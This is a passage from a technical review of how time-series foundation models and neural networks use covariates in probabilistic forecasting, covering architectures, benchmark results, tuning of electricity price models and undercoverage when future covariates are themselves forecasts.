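| Joining covariates to the input | DeepAR, Temporal Fusion Transformer | Covariate values, read alongside the target | A fixed set, chosen before training |
| One long sequence | First Moirai | Information from every block of every series | Past-only and known-future |
| Cross-attention | TimeXer | A weighted summary of the covariates | A fixed set, chosen before training |
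| Group attention | Chronos-2 | Information from all series at the same position in time | Past-only, known-future and categorical, in any number |
| Table rows | TabPFN-TS | The relation between columns and target in past rows | Known-future, including categorical |
| Trained adapter | ChronosX | Corrections to a frozen model's input and output | Past, future or both |
| Adapter fitted to one context | TFMAdapter | A regression on the frozen model's forecast and the covariates | Known-future |

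The oldest method is to join covariates to the input, as DeepAR does. The Temporal Fusion Transformer encodes past and future covariates with separate networks and joins the results (Pineda Arango, Mercado and colleagues, 2025, *ChronosX*). Because the weights are tied to particular columns, a network trained on temperature and price cannot accept a third variable without retraining.

The first Moirai avoids this limit by joining the target and all covariates into one sequence and labeling each series. Its attention layers compare every block with every other, so memory use grows with the square of the number of series.

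Attention lets one part of a network's input collect a weighted average of information from other parts. *TFMAdapter* (Dange and Sarawagi, 2025) describes TimeXer as using self-attention to link the target's blocks, then cross-attention to bring in information from the covariates.

Chronos-2 alternates between two kinds of attention:

1. It scales and patches each covariate as it does the target, and marks which values are observed. The future patches of a known-future covariate hold its values, while those of the target and of past-only covariates are blank.
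2. A time-attention layer exchanges information between the patches of one series.
3. A group-attention layer exchanges information between all the series in a task, but only between patches at the same position in time.
4. After many such pairs of layers, the head turns the target's future patches into quantiles. The model ignores its own forecasts of the covariates.

Memory use grows linearly with the number of series. With a single target, the model replaces each category, such as a type of promotion, with a number based on the target's values in that category. Ansari and colleagues had little real data with informative covariates, so they used only synthetic series to train the model to use covariates. Some of these series were linked at the same time step and others with a delay.

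TabPFN-TS represents a series as a table of time steps and uses the past rows as examples for predicting the future ones. Every future row needs a covariate value, so the model cannot use covariates known only for the past. In tests on ten kinds of synthetic series, *From Tables to Time* (2025) reports large gains from most covariates, including pulses, ramps and random walks. Covariates that followed a linear trend helped little, because the future targets lay outside the range of the past ones and TabPFN-TS does not extrapolate linear growth.

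ChronosX adds two small trainable blocks to the original Chronos. One adjusts the internal representation of each past value using the covariates at that step. The other changes the scores that Chronos converts into bin probabilities:

new scores = original scores + g(internal state, future covariates)

where g is a small network. Since every bin has its own score, a covariate can change the shape of the distribution as well as its centre. For the ice cream shop, a planned closure could move nearly all the probability to the bin at zero. On 18 real datasets, ChronosX's quantile loss was about 12% lower than that of the unmodified model. Versions with the same extra blocks but no covariates did worse, so the gain did not come only from the added parameters. The blocks need training on the user's own dataset.

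TFMAdapter needs only the context of a single forecast:

1. It runs a frozen foundation model on three past stretches and fits a simple regression that imitates the model's forecasts. The regression then supplies imitation forecasts for the whole history.
2. It fits a Gaussian process, a flexible regression method that also returns a variance, to predict the past values from the imitation forecasts and the covariates.
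3. It applies this fit to the horizon, and keeps the foundation model's own forecast wherever the variance is too high.

The variance is used only for this filter. The output is a single number per step, and Dange and Sarawagi score only point errors, which fell by 25% to 28% on average. These averages overstate the practical gain because, on eight of the 13 datasets, the covariates were the most closely correlated other series, including their future values, which a real forecaster would not have. On the five electricity markets, where the covariates were known a day ahead, Chronos-Bolt's error fell by 5.7%.

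### What covariates add on real data

In *fev-bench*, 42 of the 100 tasks have covariates that change over time. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) ran the same models with and without these covariates. They also compared forecasting several targets jointly with forecasting each one separately. The last column converts the skill scores into the change in quantile loss.

| Model and added information | Tasks | Skill without | Skill with | Change in quantile loss |
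|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, covariates | 42 | 40.9% | 47.0% | −10% |
| TabPFN-TS, covariates | 42 | 34.1% | 42.5% | −13% |
| Chronos-2, joint targets | 35 | 54.4% | 55.0% | −1% |
| Toto 1.0, joint targets | 35 | 54.1% | 54.7% | −1% |

TabPFN-TS gained more from covariates than Chronos-2 did, even though it can use only known-future covariates, which only 30 of the 42 tasks have. It also started from a weaker forecast.

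Ansari and colleagues suggest that joint modelling adds little because a long history of one series already reflects the influence of the others. This reasoning doesn't apply to covariates whose future values are known, because they carry information from after the forecast cutoff. The gain from joint modelling could also be small because the models fail to use real links between the series, and benchmark averages cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

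Covariates can also make forecasts worse, as Meyer and colleagues found for the larger t0 model on 11 of the 30 tasks with known-future covariates.

Kreusel, Hertel and colleagues (2026), in *Covariates Are the Key to Accurate Probabilistic Building Energy Forecasting*, forecast two hourly series from an office building in Germany three days ahead. The covariate combined the daily cycle with public holidays for the building's electricity use, and was the outdoor temperature for an air-conditioning unit that cools a server room. The table gives the CRPS with four weeks of context and no further training of the foundation models.

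| Model | Building electricity (kW), without → with | Air conditioning (W), without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.93 → 0.86 | 145 → 75 |
| Chronos-Bolt, after a regression on the covariate | 0.93 → 0.84 | 138 → 78 |
| Moirai 1.1 | 1.08 → 1.12 | 141 → 137 |

The study covers one building and tests on two months of electricity data and one month of air conditioning data. It used measured temperatures, so the halved CRPS assumes a perfect weather forecast.

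Moirai's poor result probably comes from its training. Its architecture accepts future covariates, but Kreusel and colleagues found that its training data contained only past covariates and its training code did not handle future ones. In a separate test, Dange and Sarawagi gave Moirai the true future values of the target as a covariate, and its forecasts were still far from perfect.

A zero-shot model has to learn a covariate's effect from examples in the context. With one week of context, Chronos-2 predicted far too much electricity use on a public holiday, even though the covariate marked the day. With 16 weeks of context, which included the last comparable holiday about 15 weeks earlier, the model lowered its forecast.

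Such gains are uneven across days, which an average over all days hides. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues, 2026) tests calendar covariates on nine hourly datasets from energy, transport, traffic and water. For the results below, they encoded each hour as the average of past values for the same hour and weekday, and treated holidays as Sundays.

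| Model | Quantile loss on holidays, without → with | Quantile loss on other days, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.92 → 0.99 | 0.504 → 0.495 |
| TabPFN-TS-3 | 2.38 → 0.93 | 0.623 → 0.542 |
| TiRex-2 | 1.81 → 1.02 | 0.590 → 0.586 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.80 → 0.79 | 0.482 → 0.490 |

Holidays were only about one day in thirty but accounted for most of the gain for every model except TabPFN-TS-3. On other days, Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3 could already infer the weekly pattern from the series. The covariate's format also mattered. When TiRex-2 received the same calendar as 32 yes-or-no columns, its loss on holidays rose from 1.81 to 1.89.

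### Tests with a known relation

When researchers construct the relation between covariate and target themselves, they know how much a model should gain from the covariate. In *Investigating simple target-covariate relationships for Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS*, Berthelier, Baranova and colleagues (2026) first supplied the target itself, including its future values, as a covariate. With a week of hourly road traffic as context and a one-day horizon, this reduced the squared error from 0.193 to 0.056 for Chronos-2 and from 0.401 to 0.003 for TabPFN-TS.

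The target was then computed as the square root of traffic, plus electricity use, minus the square of solar output. Adding these three covariates cut TabPFN-TS's error from 0.361 to 0.001, while Chronos-2's error rose slightly, from 0.186 to 0.200.

TabPFN probably has this advantage because it was trained on millions of synthetic regression problems. The advantage shrank and then reversed as Berthelier and colleagues made the target depend more on its own previous value, which made the data more like most real series.

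Delayed effects are harder for forecasters to use. Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations without Fundamentals*, forecast the flow of the Delaware River at one gauge using another gauge 100 miles away, with a lag of about 14 hours between them. Adding the second gauge's history cut the error of DLinear, a linear model with 840 parameters, by 24% (from 8.82 to 6.69). It cut Chronos-2's error by only 6% (from 7.16 to 6.74), but Chronos-2 had a lower error to begin with, so the two models finished almost level.

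Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, varied the delay directly. They generated a covariate with occasional short pulses, each followed by a fixed response in the target, much as a burst of rain raises a river. Every context contained nine earlier pulses with their responses. They ran each forecast with and without a new pulse and measured

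gain = Σ D(h) Q(h) / Σ Q(h)²

where D(h) is the change in the forecast at step h and Q(h) is the true response. A gain of 1 is correct, and 0 means no response.

With no delay, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3 responded in the right direction but too weakly. TiRex-2, t0 and CITRAS-FM hardly responded at any delay. TimesFM-3's gain dropped sharply with even a short delay, while Chronos-2's declined only at longer delays. Both responded weakly once the delay was long enough for the pulse to lie in the past. A simple regression fitted to the same context kept a substantial gain at every delay, so the context contained the information needed to estimate the response.

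Chronos-2's design may contribute to its weakness. Group attention links only patches at the same position, so a long-delayed signal has to move along one series in a time layer and across to the target in a group layer. The design still allows the model to learn such links. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues trained Chronos-2 further on synthetic series with leading covariates, its errors fell by 17% to 24%.

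Extra channels can also hurt. Choi and colleagues generated a target driven by a hidden state, supplied one noisy measurement of that state, and then added channels of three kinds:

- **Independent measurements of the same state.** These should help. TimesFM-3 kept improving as their number grew, while Chronos-2's gain peaked and then declined.
- **Exact copies of the first measurement.** These add nothing, but Chronos-2's error rose steadily with their number. CITRAS-FM's error fell.
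- **Irrelevant series.** A single one raised TiRex-2's error, and larger numbers raised those of Chronos-2 and t0. TimesFM-3 was almost unaffected.

A state-space model, which estimates a hidden state from noisy measurements, came close to the best possible result when fitted to each context, and irrelevant channels had almost no effect on its results. It had the advantage of assuming the same kind of process that generated the data. The largest number of irrelevant channels worsened the results of a more general baseline, a sparse regression on past values, more than those of any foundation model.

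In another experiment, the covariate's future values could not improve the forecast. Each target value was 0.8 times the covariate's value eight steps earlier, plus noise, and the horizon was eight steps, so the history already contained every useful value. Choi and colleagues supplied the future values anyway, then replaced them with other random draws and measured how far the median forecast moved. Ideally, it would not move at all. The lowest possible absolute error is 0.479.

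| Forecaster | Error, target only | Error with the covariate | Movement when irrelevant values change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.801 | 0.533 | 0.162 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.801 | 0.668 | 0.128 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.801 | 0.755 | 0.114 |
| CITRAS-FM | 0.804 | 0.802 | 0.020 |
| t0 | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.074 |
| Sparse regression fitted to the context | – | 0.493 | 0.030 |

The movements are small beside the noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.6, but a user can still shift a forecast by editing an irrelevant column. Supplying the useless future values also made TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 more accurate than supplying the covariate's history alone. The way a user enters a covariate can therefore affect the forecast even when the information is the same.

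### Better scores and better calibration

Quantile loss also rewards discrimination, meaning forecasts that vary with the circumstances, so a covariate can lower the loss without improving average calibration. Suppose the ice cream shop's demand is normal with standard deviation 10, and its mean is 100 tubs on ordinary days and 130 on promotion days, which are one day in five. A forecaster who knows these figures but not which days have promotions sets the 0.9 quantile at about 130 tubs every day. One who also knows the promotion schedule sets it at 113 on ordinary days and 143 on promotion days.

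| Forecaster | Runs short, all days | Runs short, ordinary days | Runs short, promotion days | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the schedule | 10% | 0.1% | 49% | $3.20 |
| With the schedule | 10% | 10% | 10% | $1.75 |

The promotion schedule cuts the loss by 45%, entirely through better discrimination. But it does improve conditional calibration, because the forecast without it is far too low on promotion days.

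The ratio of the quantile loss to the absolute error of the median gives an indirect check on real forecasts. For a calibrated normal forecast scored at the usual nine quantile levels, the ratio is about 0.77. It rises towards 1 when outcomes fall far outside the predicted range, though heavy tails also raise it. In the calendar study, adding covariates lowered Chronos-2's ratio on holidays from 0.86 to 0.79, the same as on ordinary days, and TimesFM-3's from 0.85 to 0.79. This suggests that the holiday intervals were too narrow for the errors without calendar information, and that adding it largely corrected them.

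Chronos-2's forecasts of the air-conditioning unit show no such change. Adding temperature as an input cut both the absolute error and the CRPS by 48%, so their ratio stayed at 0.79. The forecasts became more accurate and sharper, with no sign of better or worse calibration.

There is little direct evidence on how covariates affect coverage. *fev-bench*, *ChronosX* and both studies by Kreusel and colleagues score forecasts by quantile loss, CRPS or point error, none of which measures coverage. Choi and colleagues report the coverage of 80% intervals on three real tasks, with the history of one covariate as input. Across Chronos-2, TimesFM-3, TiRex-2 and t0, coverage was 69% to 71% for electricity demand with temperature, 72% to 84% for wind power with wind speed, and 77% to 83% for shop sales with customer numbers. Forecasts that used predicted covariates had lower coverage, but Choi and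 colleagues did not compare either set with forecasts from the target alone, so it is unknown whether the covariates moved coverage towards 80% or away from it.

A user can run a model with and without a covariate and compare coverage on the days when the covariate matters, but this takes a long time if those days are rare. A year has about a dozen public holidays. If the hours of a holiday tend to be covered or missed together, an estimate of 80% coverage from one year of holidays has a standard error of more than 11 percentage points.

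## Tuning and scaling probabilistic models with exogenous inputs

Before a covariate can improve a forecast, someone must choose it, decide how many past values to include and set how strongly the network may react to it. Day-ahead electricity prices illustrate the work involved. In most of Europe, an auction at noon sets the prices for all 24 hours of the next day. The most expensive power plant needed to meet demand often determines the price, so strong wind lowers prices by displacing gas and coal plants. A price forecaster therefore needs predictions of demand and of wind and solar output as well as past prices.

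### How inputs multiply the choices

Marcjasz, Narajewski and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional neural networks for electricity price forecasting*, trained a network with two hidden layers to output a separate distribution for each hourly price in Germany. They considered 14 groups of inputs:

- hourly prices from one, two, three and seven days earlier (4 groups)
- hourly demand forecasts for the target day, the day before and a week before (3)
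- hourly forecasts of wind and solar output for the target day and the day before (2)
- the latest prices of coal, gas, oil and carbon emission allowances (4)
- the day of the week (1)

The network can use or ignore each of the 14 groups, which gives 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, and a fifteenth group would double that number. Choosing one of six activation functions (the formulas that transform a layer's output) for each of the two layers multiplies the number of combinations by 36. The layer sizes, the learning rate and the strengths of several L1 penalties also need values. An L1 penalty adds the absolute size of the weights to the loss, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

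The choice of distribution adds more settings. A normal distribution has two parameters per hour. The Johnson SU distribution has four, which control location (ξ), scale (λ), skewness (γ) and tail weight (δ). Its quantile at level τ is

q(τ) = ξ + λ × sinh((z − γ) / δ)

where z is the standard normal quantile at the same level. A smaller δ gives heavier tails. Marcjasz and colleagues gave each parameter its own penalty, so that the location could depend on many inputs and the tail weight on few.

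### Why the spread and tails are harder to tune

An input's effect on the spread usually takes far more data to detect than its effect on the mean. Suppose that windy days lower the price at a given hour by two standard deviations of the noise and make the noise 20% wider. The difference in the mean reaches two standard errors after about three windy and three calm days. The difference in spread takes about 120 days of each kind, because a single error is weak evidence of how large errors usually are. If the noise has heavy tails, with a kurtosis of 9 instead of the normal distribution's 3, it takes about 480 days of each kind.

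There is even less evidence about the tails. Distributions with nearly the same quantiles from 0.1 to 0.9 can differ greatly outside that range, so only the rare extreme prices can show how heavy the tails are. In four years of data, about 15 prices for each hour of the day fall below their true 0.01 quantile. Splitting them by windy or calm day and by weekday or weekend leaves three or four in each group on average. A network that lets every input influence the tails can easily fit noise in those few days.

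### Four searches and their average

Marcjasz and colleagues used Optuna, a program that chooses new settings based on the results of earlier trials. In each trial, they trained the network on three years of data and scored it on the fourth, retraining it after every 28 days. Each trial therefore required training 13 networks, and a search of 2,048 trials required 26,624. They ran four searches for each distribution.

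The searches selected largely the same inputs, which were recent prices, the target day's demand and renewable forecasts, the previous day's renewable forecasts and the gas price, but they selected different networks. Among the Johnson SU versions, the number of weights between the two hidden layers ranged from about 54,000 to 540,000. The four winning configurations had validation scores within 2% of one another, but their scores on the test period, from mid-2019 to the end of 2020, differed by up to 10%.

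Luck in the selection is probably part of the explanation. If 2,048 candidates were equally good and chance moved each validation score by 1%, the best would look about 3.4% better than average. The market also changed during the pandemic in 2020.

Averaging the four networks scored better than any single network. The table shows the pinball loss averaged over 99 quantile levels. The last two columns give the number of hours, out of 24, for which a statistical test found no significant error in coverage.

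| Forecast | Pinball loss | Hours passing, 50% intervals | Hours passing, 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson SU, quantiles averaged | 1.299 | 14 | 13 |
| Johnson SU, densities averaged | 1.304 | 1 | 4 |
| Normal, quantiles averaged | 1.348 | 13 | 20 |
| Normal, densities averaged | 1.351 | 2 | 6 |
| Point network plus quantile regression | 1.399 | 6 | 10 |
| Linear regression plus quantile regression | 1.575 | 10 | 8 |
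| Recent price plus past errors | 3.585 | 21 | 23 |

Without averaging, the distributional networks did worse than a network that predicts a single price, followed by a quantile regression. The Johnson SU distribution beat the normal by about 4%, which is less than the spread between searches, so a comparison based on one search for each could have favored either distribution. The two ways of averaging have almost the same loss but very different coverage. We would expect this if averaging densities makes the distributions too wide, as Schulz and Lerch found. The crudest method has the best coverage and by far the worst loss, so coverage alone is a poor target for a search.

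### Pretrained models on the same problem

Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, compared this kind of network with pretrained models in three countries from 2021 to 2025. They retuned the Johnson SU network every year, with four searches of 500 trials, and retrained it every day. They did not train the pretrained models on prices for the study. The table gives the average CRPS in euros per megawatt-hour.

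| Model | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 9.15 | 9.61 | 8.15 |
| Johnson SU network | 10.70 | 10.96 | 9.30 |
| Chronos-2 | 11.80 | 10.74 | 9.46 |
| Linear regression with conformal intervals | 12.23 | 11.44 | 10.06 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 14.26 | 12.75 | 10.54 |
| Moirai 2.0, prices only | 16.20 | 13.37 | 11.33 |

TabPFN-3, which predicts missing values in tables, had a CRPS 12% to 15% lower than the Johnson SU network's in every country. Its developers pretrained it only on synthetic data, so its pretraining data cannot have included the test prices. The pretraining data of Chronos-2 and other models pretrained partly on real series might have included them.

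Pretraining removed the search over network settings, but Lipiecki and Weron still gave TabPFN-3 the same hand-picked lags as the Johnson SU network. Picking lags may matter less than it once did, since TabPFN-TS-3 received whole series instead and had a CRPS within 3% of TabPFN-3's.

The ranking changed when Lipiecki and Weron used the forecasts to trade power with a battery, buying at a cheap hour and selling later the same day. In the most cautious strategy, the trader does not buy above the forecast's 0.75 quantile or sell below its 0.25 quantile. With these limits, the Johnson SU network earned the most in all three countries (86,123 euros in Germany, against 80,768 for TabPFN-3). With no price limits, TabPFN models earned slightly more.

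These profits are weak evidence about forecast quality. Looser limits never reduced a model's total profit, so a forecast with wider intervals could earn more just because its limits blocked fewer trades. Lipiecki and Weron also point out that the profits are not proper scores.

Pretrained models have a clearer lead over general-purpose methods. *FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 54 energy datasets and found a median point error of 0.472 for Chronos-2 with covariates and 0.474 for TiRex-2. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, reached 0.611 even though it was trained and tuned on each dataset. The benchmark did not include networks designed for a single market, which are probably harder to beat on prices.

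### Fine-tuning with covariates

Fine-tuning, which continues a pretrained model's training on the user's own data, brings back some of the tuning work. Lettner, El Ashhab and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Performance-Efficiency Trade-off of Foundation Models in Probabilistic Electricity Price Forecasting*, fine-tuned Moirai and ChronosX on German prices and tested them on 2024 data. They also trained a small 115,000-parameter network followed by a quantile regression, then added groups of covariates such as demand, power generation and gas prices.

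| Model | CRPS with prices and calendar | CRPS with more covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | 16.87 | 15.98 to 16.27 |
| Fine-tuned Moirai | 14.22 | 18.39 to 18.97 |

No group of extra covariates significantly improved ChronosX on the validation data. Moirai did worse with the extra covariates than without any fine-tuning (16.63). Testing the groups on Moirai used 10.33 kilowatt-hours of electricity, 28 times as much as fine-tuning it once on prices and calendar data.

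Lettner and colleagues tested the models with weaker covariates than a real trader would have. For the target day, they supplied each covariate's value from the same hour one week earlier, so the models received the previous week's wind power instead of a forecast for that day. The results therefore show that extra inputs can harm a fine-tuned model, but they do not rule out that good forecasts of demand and wind would help.

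Training on more records improved the small network more than adding inputs did. After training on 14 neighbouring price zones, it matched ChronosX with a CRPS of about 13.6, using only prices and calendar data. Lettner and colleagues caution that a difference in how they fitted the quantile regression may have contributed. They ran each configuration only once and treat gaps below about 0.5 as ties.

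An option that takes less computation is to freeze the pretrained model and train a small addition. In *LightGTS-Cov*, Shang, Yao and colleagues (2026) added about 100,000 parameters to a model with a million. The addition computes a correction from the covariates and adds it to the original forecast. They trained it on squared error, so the output is a single number, and a covariate that indicates more uncertainty without changing the expected price does not change the forecast.

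### The cost of many series

For Chronos-2, Lipiecki and Weron treated each hour of the day as its own daily series. This turned seven variables into 76 series, 24 each for price, demand and renewable output and 4 for fuels and carbon. With 1,449 days of history and patches of 16 days, each series has about 91 patches.

If a transformer joined everything into one sequence, as the first Moirai does, attention would compare 76 × 91 = 6,916 patches with one another, which takes 48 million comparisons per layer. Chronos-2 alternates between two smaller tasks:

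- along time, within each series: 76 × 91² ≈ 630,000 comparisons
- across series, at each position in time: 91 × 76² ≈ 530,000 comparisons

The total is about one-fortieth as large. Doubling the number of series would double the first figure and quadruple the second.

The amount of computation also depends on how often the forecast needs updating. Pichler, Podest and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge*, found that Chronos-2 has to reprocess its whole context whenever new data arrive, while TiRex-2 updates a state of fixed size. For a single series, TiRex-2's update took 14 milliseconds on a server graphics processor. Covariates multiply the computation per update by a constant factor in both designs.

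Attention across series does not always improve forecasts enough to justify the extra computation. In *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) replaced it with an ordinary layer in iTransformer, a network built around it. The squared error changed by less than 1% on electricity, weather and traffic data and fell by 7% on solar data. They scored only point forecasts, and the series were joint targets, not covariates with known future values.

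Forecasting the covariates along with the target makes the problem larger. For prices and weather, the joint distribution is

P(prices, weather) = P(prices | weather) × P(weather)

A trader who already has a weather forecast needs only the distribution of prices given the weather, but a network that treats weather as an output also has to learn the distribution of the weather itself. In the electricity case, adding hourly demand and renewable output to the targets raises the number of values to forecast from 24 to 72, and the number of distinct entries in their covariance matrix from 300 to 2,628. A low-rank covariance would need fewer parameters, but the network would still have to learn to forecast the wind. If the loss weights all outputs equally, only a third of it comes from prices. Chronos-2 and t0 therefore take covariates as inputs and leave errors in forecasting them out of the loss.

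### Larger models

Within a model family, size has little effect on calibration. The results below come from *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, which tested the models without covariates. Moirai-MoE is a version of Moirai that sends different inputs through different sub-networks.

| Family and sizes compared | Pooled PCE | Horizon-wise PCE | QCE |
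|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai, small → large | 0.053 → 0.048 | 0.086 → 0.078 | 0.128 → 0.123 |
| Moirai-MoE, small → base | 0.052 → 0.053 | 0.084 → 0.083 | 0.123 → 0.120 |
| Chronos-T5, small → base | 0.104 → 0.102 | 0.125 → 0.124 | 0.152 → 0.149 |
| Chronos-Bolt, small → base | 0.052 → 0.051 | 0.083 → 0.080 | 0.123 → 0.120 |

The large Moirai has 311 million parameters and the small one 14 million, but the large model's pooled error is only 0.005 lower. Chronos-T5 and Chronos-Bolt have different outputs and training losses, and the gap between their pooled errors is ten times as large. Output and loss probably matter more for calibration than size does.

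Larger models can be more accurate, though not reliably. Meyer and colleagues report that the larger t0 model, with 2.5 times as many parameters, had a 4% lower CRPS on GIFT-Eval than the smaller one. On hourly Texas electricity prices, both models had 38% lower absolute error than a simple baseline.

Toto 2.0 has the widest range of sizes. Pichler and colleagues list the models on the fev-bench leaderboard that no other model beats on both accuracy and speed. The list includes the 22-million-parameter version of Toto 2.0 but not the 2.5-billion-parameter version, which a much smaller model matched or beat on both. One reason may be that Toto 2.0 does not accept covariates, which many of the benchmark's tasks provide.

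Larger networks can also depend more on tuning. With default settings, three sizes of Lettner and colleagues' small network scored 16.96, 27.99 and 41.90, from smallest to largest. After a separate tuning search for each size, they scored 16.87, 17.07 and 16.57. Tuning greatly improved the two larger versions but did not make them clearly better than the smallest.

### Comparisons with unequal inputs

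The effect of covariates can be mistaken for the effect of architecture. The original PatchTST uses no calendar information, but the original iTransformer does. Moretti and colleagues tested both networks on solar power data with and without calendar information. The table shows the squared error.

| Calendar information | PatchTST | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither network | 0.225 | 0.221 |
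| Both networks | 0.196 | 0.197 |
| As in the original versions | 0.225 | 0.197 |

Comparing the original versions suggests that iTransformer's design cuts the error by 12%, but the two networks have almost the same error when they receive the same inputs. Moretti and colleagues conclude that researchers should give every method in a comparison the same inputs and should not mix new results with published ones unless the test conditions were identical.

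Lipiecki and Weron's electricity results should also be read with caution, because Moirai 2.0, which finished last, was the only model without demand and wind forecasts. In a fair test of tuned models, each would also get the same search budget and several independent searches, because two searches for the same network can differ by 10%.

Marcjasz and colleagues call their average pinball loss the CRPS, but Lipiecki and Weron point out that it is only half the CRPS. The best result Marcjasz and colleagues report, 1.30, is therefore a CRPS of 2.60. Comparing the published number directly with true CRPS values would make the network's error look half as large as it is.

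## When future exogenous values are uncertain or new

Many known-future covariates are forecasts. A power company planning for tomorrow, for example, has only a temperature forecast. Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, call a forecast ex-ante if it uses predicted covariate values and ex-post if it uses the values that later occurred. Ex-post tests, such as the office-building study in which measured temperature halved the CRPS, make covariates look more accurate than they are in daily use. Errors in predicted covariates harm the intervals more than the point forecasts, because most networks treat a predicted covariate as exact.

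### The variance that a plug-in forecast leaves out

Let X be the future covariate and Y the target, both given the history. The law of total variance splits the target's variance into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | X)] + Var(E[Y | X])

The variance of a forecast has two parts, the noise that would remain even if we knew the future covariate and the variance that comes from not knowing it. If a network is given one predicted value of the covariate as if it were exact, its predictive distribution includes only the first part.

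Suppose the target equals the covariate plus noise. The covariate forecast has an error with standard deviation 1, the noise has standard deviation 0.5, and both are normal and independent. The target's variance around its forecast is then 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The correct 80% interval is ±1.43, but the network's interval is ±0.64, which covers only 43% of outcomes.

The coverage shortfall grows with r, the ratio of the spread caused by the covariate error to the spread of the noise. A nominal 80% interval has coverage 2Φ(1.28/√(1 + r²)) − 1.

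| Ratio r | Coverage of the stated 80% interval | Correct width divided by stated width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.12 |
| 1 | 64% | 1.41 |
| 2 | 43% | 2.24 |
| 4 | 24% | 4.12 |

A covariate that explains the target well leaves little noise, which makes the ratio r large. The most informative covariates can therefore cause the worst undercoverage. r also grows with the horizon, because weather forecasts get worse further ahead while the noise may stay the same.

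### Models that received their own covariate forecasts

In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi and colleagues measured this loss on three tasks. The targets were a week of hourly electricity load (with air temperature as the covariate), two days of wind-turbine power (with wind speed) and 48 days of shop sales (with customer numbers). They made each forecast in three ways:

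1. Direct: the model forecasts the target and the covariate together from their histories.
2. Median path: the researchers supply the model's own median covariate forecast as a known-future covariate, and the model forecasts the target again.
3. Trajectories: they draw 100 covariate paths from the direct forecast, using a copula to link the steps. They run the model once for each path and mix the 100 target distributions.

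The median path adds no information because it comes from the same model and histories. The table shows the coverage of the 80% intervals for the direct, median-path and trajectory methods, in that order.

| Model | Load | Wind power | Shop sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 69% → 46% → 66% | 72% → 46% → 65% | 77% → 37% → 74% |
| TimesFM-3 | 71% → 53% → 67% | 72% → 26% → 73% | 83% → 37% → 78% |
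| TiRex-2 | 71% → 61% → 66% | 84% → 31% → 80% | 82% → 48% → 78% |
| t0 | 70% → 59% → 65% | 80% → 30% → 69% | 82% → 37% → 80% |
| CITRAS-FM | 46% → 39% → 43% | 53% → 34% → 44% | 67% → 57% → 57% |

With the median path, coverage fell and quantile loss rose in all 15 cases. Using trajectories improved both measures in every case and recovered a median of 77% of the lost coverage.

On wind power, using the median path made the point forecasts of all five models 1% to 3% more accurate but made their intervals much too narrow. TiRex-2's absolute error fell from 212 to 205, while the width of its intervals fell from 620 to 71 units and their coverage from 84% to 31%. A comparison based only on point error would therefore favor the forecast with the far less reliable intervals.

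This may be because a turbine's output rises with wind speed until it reaches its maximum, and the median of an increasing function is the function's value at the median input. Using the median wind speed therefore does little harm to the median power forecast, but it removes most of the spread. Narrow intervals would be right if the wind speed were known. When Choi and colleagues supplied the wind speeds that later occurred, TiRex-2's quantile loss fell to a fifth of its direct value and its intervals covered 90% of outcomes.

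The problem also occurs outside neural networks, in a state-space model fitted to each wind-power history. Its intervals covered 82% of outcomes when it forecast power directly, 41% when it used its own mean covariate path, and 80% when it used 100 covariate paths drawn from its fitted joint distribution.

Propagation through the foundation models leaves a larger gap, partly because their covariate forecasts were also too narrow. On the load task, the 80% temperature intervals from Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 covered only 68% to 71% of observed values. In the main comparison, each path's target distribution also stopped at its 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. Extending the tails beyond them raised Chronos-2's load coverage from 66% to 68%.

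### Covariates that become less reliable

A zero-shot model learns a covariate's effect from the context, so its estimate of that effect is wrong if the covariate's quality changes at the cutoff. Choi and colleagues tested this with a simulated target and covariate that both follow one slowly changing hidden state. They replaced the covariate's past values, future values or both with an unrelated series that fluctuates in the same way. The table gives Chronos-2's absolute error, which was 0.802 when the model used only the target's history.

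| Past covariate values | Future covariate values | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | Informative | 0.589 |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 0.800 |
| Unrelated | Informative | 0.808 |
| Informative | Unrelated | 1.259 |

When the covariate's past values were already unrelated to the target, the model ignored the covariate and its 80% intervals covered 79% of outcomes. When the covariate became unrelated only after the cutoff, the intervals were a quarter narrower and covered 45%. Intervals from the fitted state-space model, whose equations match the simulation, also covered 45%. The history contained no sign of the change, so we can infer little about the quality of the networks from this failure.

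CITRAS-FM's intervals still covered 76% of the actual values, but only because the model barely uses covariates. When the covariates were informative throughout, its error was 0.694, compared with 0.58 to 0.60 for the other four models.

Even when the supplied future values kept a correlation of 0.75 with the informative series, coverage for the other four models was 9 to 16 percentage points lower than when the history had the same defect. Many real systems have this mismatch because they store measured temperatures for the past but supply forecast temperatures for the horizon.

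Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, added random noise to the future covariates in real electricity data. One unit of noise equals the typical error of an ARIMA forecast of that covariate. The table shows the absolute error of day-ahead load forecasts for California, where the covariates were solar output, wind output and regional temperatures. TimesNet is a convolutional network that they trained on the same data.

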